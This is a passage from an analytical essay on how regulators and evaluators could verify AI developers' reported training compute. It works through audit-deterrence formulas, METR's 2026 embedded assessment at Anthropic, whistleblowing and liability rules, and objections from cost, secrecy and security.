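| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Audit always detects | Detects 66% of the time | Detects 17% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
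| 1 | 50% | 76% | No rate is enough |
| 3 | 25% | 38% | No rate is enough |
| 9 | 10% | 15% | 59% |
| 19 | 5% | 8% | 29% |

Even frequent audits can't deter a developer from filing false information if they rarely catch falsehoods, unless the penalty is enormous. When the penalty is small, audits need a high detection rate. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information comes to $365,000 a year. If the false information were worth $1 million a year to the developer, and the developer lost that gain when caught, auditing every filing would deter it only if the audits caught at least 73% of falsehoods.

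A developer that keeps cheating risks being caught each time it files a report. With a 15% audit rate and a 66% detection rate, the chance of being caught is about 10% for one report and 57% over eight.

The model gives a less obvious result if the auditor doesn't commit to a rate and both sides respond to each other. The auditor then audits just often enough to leave the developer indifferent, and the developer cheats with probability

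q = c / (d × L)

where c is the cost of an audit and L is the value to the auditor of catching a false report. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula. Raising it leads the auditor to check less often and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged, whereas cheaper or more accurate audits reduce cheating. An auditor can avoid this outcome by announcing a rate above the cut-off and keeping to it. It should draw the dates at random, since the American pollution monitors showed what happens when everyone knows the schedule.

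These formulas need a value for b, but nobody outside a company knows how much it would gain by declaring a false compute figure. For a company racing its rivals, that gain could be billions of dollars.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a leading developer's data so far took place at Anthropic in 2026. METR, the evaluator that analysed OpenAI's loss record, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

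The staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal benchmark scores, headcount, spending on AI agents, measures of algorithmic efficiency and, in many areas, training compute figures, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR itself concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to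 AI, guessing that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

The most valuable finding for estimating compute was METR's confident conclusion that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have been growing, but its growth had not sped up enough to explain the scores. No outsider could have established this from public figures. A monitor who inferred compute from capability might have assumed that compute's growth rate on the logarithmic scale had doubled too. That would turn fivefold yearly growth into 25-fold, and overestimate the compute used in a run one year later by a factor of five.

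The finding also fits Sam McCandlish's statement a month later that most Claude models had low training compute. The finding and the statement aren't fully independent, since both depend on Anthropic's records, but METR's staff examined those records and had no product to sell.

Readers can't check the finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Bot Mutiny adds that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part midway. If so, the study did not verify the figure that an allocation disclosure would contain.

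Access was most useful when METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers with a lower estimate than Anthropic's own.

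METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

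In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. This criticism makes it less likely that METR was simply telling Anthropic what it wanted to hear in its later findings.

### Embedded evaluators

A study that ends in October can't cover a training run that begins the following January, but embedded evaluators work inside the company continuously. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators and compared them to supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

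In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. These terms are much better for outsiders than those of the eleven-week study. An evaluator could probably publish a run's total compute without revealing anything in those categories. Anthropic also expects evaluators from several organisations to monitor its published metrics, including compute allocation.

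Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it evaluates, and works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

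Gyges wrote a month before the October terms, which address part of the complaint by letting METR publish freely. They don't address the point about authority, because Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending it would hurt Anthropic's reputation, since people would notice the evaluators leaving, and that may be enough to protect routine findings. It is less likely to be enough in a serious dispute, when a monitor would need the evaluators most. A legal right of access would remove this weakness.

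### Whistleblowers and liability

A false compute figure is hard to keep secret inside a company. The engineers who run the clusters, the finance staff who pay for them and the researchers who plan the runs would all have reason to notice. If 20 people knew that a figure was false and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 64%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a company that frightens one employee out of reporting probably frightens the others too.

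The law can make whistleblowing more likely. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. Since Anthropic's listing, its employees have been able to use that programme if they know that the company's filings contain a material falsehood. However, whistleblowers are a poor source of routine figures, and a regulator has to check their claims too.

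Liability works earlier, by making the company check itself. Dean and Larsen would start by putting allocation disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them into financial filings or regulation with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false disclosure would order internal checks that no outsider could perform. In the inspection game, liability raises both F and d.

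Securities law is stricter than most of the AI rules. Investors who sue over a material misstatement in a newly listed company's registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But "material" means important to investors. A 30% error in one model's declared training compute could put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold without affecting the share price. A regulator who wants accurate compute figures therefore needs a separate penalty for misreporting them.

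### Cost, secrecy and security

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. METR's study took about half a person-year of its staff's time and a good deal of help from two Anthropic researchers. At 2024 prices, re-running 3% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $4 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute. A full-time auditor and a detailed workload log would burden small developers much more, which is a reason to limit these duties by fleet size.

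Secrecy is a more serious objection. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

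Keeping information from competitors is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a compute total, which shows how much a developer spent on a run but not how it used the money so effectively. Auditors can also review the details and publish only the total, or publish it after a delay. A six-month delay would make the figure less useful to competitors, but also to a monitor trying to estimate current progress.

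Sharing information among rivals also has legal risks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law may treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The law firm also lists trade secrets as a risk. Each company can report to an auditor without an agreement with its rivals, so the antitrust problem comes mainly from joint slowdowns. An auditor that works for several developers would still need strict rules against passing information between them.

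The security objection is that every additional person with access could leak or steal something, and that a single database of all workloads, with links to code and transcripts, would attract spies. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the records on their own premises and having auditors use company hardware, as METR's embedded staff do. Most entries in a compute balance need only chip-hours, dates and a category, so auditors could inspect the code and data for a random sample of entries and leave the rest sealed. Rival states would not give each other's inspectors nearly the access employees have, so they would have to wait for equipment like Cankaya's or settle for counting chips and metering power.
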